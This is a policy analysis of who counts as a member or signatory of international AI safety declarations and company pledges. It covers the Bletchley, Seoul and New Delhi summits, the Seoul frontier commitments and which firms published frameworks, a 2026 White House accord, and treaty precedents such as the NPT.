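According to the published lists, Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed only the Bletchley text, while Mexico and New Zealand endorsed only the Seoul one. Ireland may have considered the EU's signature enough. China attended the Seoul summit, and its reason for not signing is unclear. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) suggests that Beijing may have been reluctant to support what it saw as a Western-centred approach.

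The leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a shorter text, the Seoul Declaration. China's absence from it is less informative, because the same eleven participants had already met without China to discuss safety testing on the second day at Bletchley, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). From the beginning, the summits had a smaller group for more specific work and a larger one that included China.

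Doubt about membership probably did not make the commitments weaker. The UK government published the names of the Seoul signatories, and there is no sign that any of them dropped the work on thresholds because it was unsure whether Kenya or Chile was bound. It is more likely that the commitments weakened because each host chose a different focus and because the Trump administration, which took office three weeks before the Paris summit, was much less interested in international safety rules. The Seoul promise was also weak to begin with, because ministers had promised to develop proposals, not to adopt them.

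The New Delhi Declaration has the least certain list of endorsers. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) gives 88 countries in its headline but counts the EU among them. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91 countries and organisations. The figures are mostly compatible, because Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit. They raised the number of countries from 86 to 89, which makes 91 endorsers with the two organisations. As with Pax Silica's conflicting totals, the confusion has done no visible harm, because no benefit or duty depends on being on the list.

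### A proposal for criteria

Shortly before the Paris summit, 30 researchers suggested a more stable way to choose participants. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) compared four models: the host invites whom it likes, a fixed group admits members by set criteria, a permanent core meets with the host's guests, or every country may come. They recommended two tracks. Track 1 would cover the most advanced AI and have limited membership, while Track 2 would cover uses of AI in the public interest and include many more countries.

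For Track 1, they proposed criteria that participants would review periodically:

- national AI capabilities
- jurisdiction over organisations that develop state-of-the-art AI
- a concentration of expert talent
- established or developing regulation.

Using these criteria, they named the EU and 15 countries as possible members, including the United States, China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

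The criteria would not settle a dispute over membership, because Velasco and colleagues join them with "and/or" and attach no numbers. Israel and Brazil both attended Bletchley but are not among the 16 proposed members, though either could claim to be developing regulation. Six of the 16 places would go to the EU and five of its members. Compute appears only in a table of options, as "FLOP?".

The status of companies is also unsettled. Velasco and colleagues propose adding the leading AI companies to Track 1, but say the companies could be observers if only countries may be members. Two of the co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would presumably get a place either way. An observer can explain how its models work, but governments would find it harder to hold an observer to a declaration than to hold a member to one.

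Even so, the proposal would have helped with the problem at the Seoul and Paris summits by putting the United States and China in a small group with a continuing agenda. A change of host would then have been less likely to end the work on thresholds. Velasco and colleagues also advised concentrating political declarations on Track 1. The New Delhi summit instead produced one declaration for everyone.

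### The Seoul company commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit. They promised to assess the risks of their models, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. They also promised to publish a safety framework explaining these measures before the Paris summit. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined them in February 2025, days before that summit, according to MLex (2025).

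METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of who has published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve of the twenty in December 2025, ten months after the deadline for the original signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives the status of the others:

| Status in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
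| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The six companies in the last row were on a public list of signatories and clearly had to publish something. Their failure to do so is defection, although they faced at most some embarrassment. IBM and Samsung are harder to judge because their compliance depends on what counts as a framework for severe risks. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

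All three Chinese signatories are in the last row. They may have felt bound by a different text, since China has its own AI Safety Commitments. METR cites an article from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, on how closely those commitments resemble the Seoul ones. A Chinese company could therefore claim to keep the substance of its Seoul promise without having published what it said it would.

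An earlier pledge shows how unclear terms can give a company an excuse. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of four leading developers had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access to unreleased models that they had agreed to at Bletchley. But the published statement from Bletchley names ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, and records that they "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together, so it is hard to tell whether a company that delayed had broken a promise. A text with dates and named models would have left less doubt, though the companies might not have agreed to it.

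### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding".

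Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord sets out what companies that train and deploy frontier models should do, not just what the six signatories will do. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks, so they have accepted similar duties elsewhere. If one of them had no external auditor, the White House could accuse it of ignoring a national standard, and the company could reply that it never agreed to one.

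The accord became more specific within ten weeks. On 3 December officials met the signatories, which agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company would also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then. These dates were probably easier to add because there were only six signatories and everyone knew who they were. The companies may still miss the dates, and the accord provides no penalty if they do.

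The government has been less open about another voluntary scheme. In August it met leading companies to reduce confusion about how it would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) describes smaller companies' discontent in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. A start-up that cannot read the rules can hardly tell whether it should follow them or whether its larger competitors do.

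### Mergers and new developers

A list of companies can become unclear without anyone joining or leaving it. Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI, which was already part of his rocket company SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The White House named SpaceX, not xAI, among the companies at the December meeting. It matters which company counts as the signatory because the accord requires a committee of the company's board. SpaceX's directors also oversee rockets and satellites, while a board for xAI alone might have little power over the parent company.

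Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff in March 2024, two months before Inflection signed the Seoul commitments. Inflection has not published a safety framework, but its former researchers work for Microsoft, which has published one. If a developer lost its staff and also sold its chips and models, it could remain a signatory with nothing left for the commitments to cover, while a buyer that had never signed could use those chips and models without having made any commitment.

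Pledges could deal with this by covering the whole corporate group and requiring any buyer to confirm or reject the commitments publicly within, say, 90 days. An unwilling buyer could still reject them, because companies that sign voluntarily can also leave, but the rejection would be visible.

The absence of new leading developers is a more serious gap. The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released a model that rivalled much more expensive American ones. Neither it nor Alibaba, another leading Chinese developer, is among the twenty Seoul signatories. As with Kyoto's annex, the list stayed fixed while the important activity moved outside it. This is not unclear membership, because both companies are plainly absent.

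A law can cover new developers more easily than a pledge can. California's SB 53 would automatically apply to a start-up founded next year once it trained a large enough model, provided California had jurisdiction over it. The organisers of a pledge would have to invite the start-up to join, and it could decline.

### The case for deliberate ambiguity

Diplomats often leave membership vague on purpose, for good reasons. A vague text lets rivals meet without either appearing to give in, and lets a hesitant government make a small commitment before a larger one. It also lets governments work together before they settle who represents a territory or whether a state has left. Some agreements would never start if governments had to answer every question about membership first.

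The Bletchley Declaration is the main evidence for the idea that vagueness brings rivals together. The United States and China endorsed the same text on the dangers of frontier AI while the United States was tightening its chip controls against China. The declaration lists the "countries represented" and has no class of members with special duties. China declined the more specific Seoul statement, then endorsed the looser ones in Paris and New Delhi. The United States rejected the Paris text and endorsed the New Delhi one. Both governments evidently returned because the terms were vague, but neither had to change anything it was doing.

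Experts can go further than governments if nobody has to take responsibility for the result. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks. The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, published the report in November 2026. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the group that produced it, which included people from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent as well as British and French organisations. The report states that it does not represent the position of any person, institution or country. Fewer than 30% of the countries, so at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and verification was also weak. Government delegates would have found it awkward to agree on such findings about their own countries.

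Nuclear history gives some support to the idea that states join agreements in steps. France refused to sign the NPT in 1968 but said it would behave as if it had. It took part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which did not require NPT membership, from the 1970s and joined the treaty in 1992. The steps may have helped, but they took 24 years, and the end of the Cold War probably mattered more. In a smaller and faster example, New Zealand signed the Seoul statement in May 2024 and joined the Bletchley Declaration that October.

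The evidence from companies is less encouraging. Brookings thought Beijing probably let Zhipu sign the Seoul commitments as a "trial balloon", to learn what would happen if Chinese developers took part. MiniMax and 01.AI signed nine months later, which looks like gradual progress, but none of the three had gone on to publish a framework by December 2025.

Ambiguity about membership has worked best in disputes over recognition. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, made the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union depositaries. A government could sign with any depositary that recognised it. East Germany signed in Moscow, so the United States did not have to treat it as a state. Taiwan signed in Washington. The NPT used the same arrangement five years later.

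But these treaties were vague only about who counted as a state. East Germany had the same duty not to test as everyone else, and other governments could detect a test in the atmosphere whether or not they recognised the country responsible as a state. The AI declarations are mostly vague about duties instead, which makes them easy to sign but gives a government little reason to restrain its own developers.

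An AI treaty could copy the arrangement by naming both the United States and China as depositaries and applying the same cap on training to every government that signed with either. Taiwan could then deposit its acceptance in Washington. Beijing might still object. When it joined the NPT in 1992, it declared Taiwan's signature of that treaty null and void, but the inspections in Taiwan continued.
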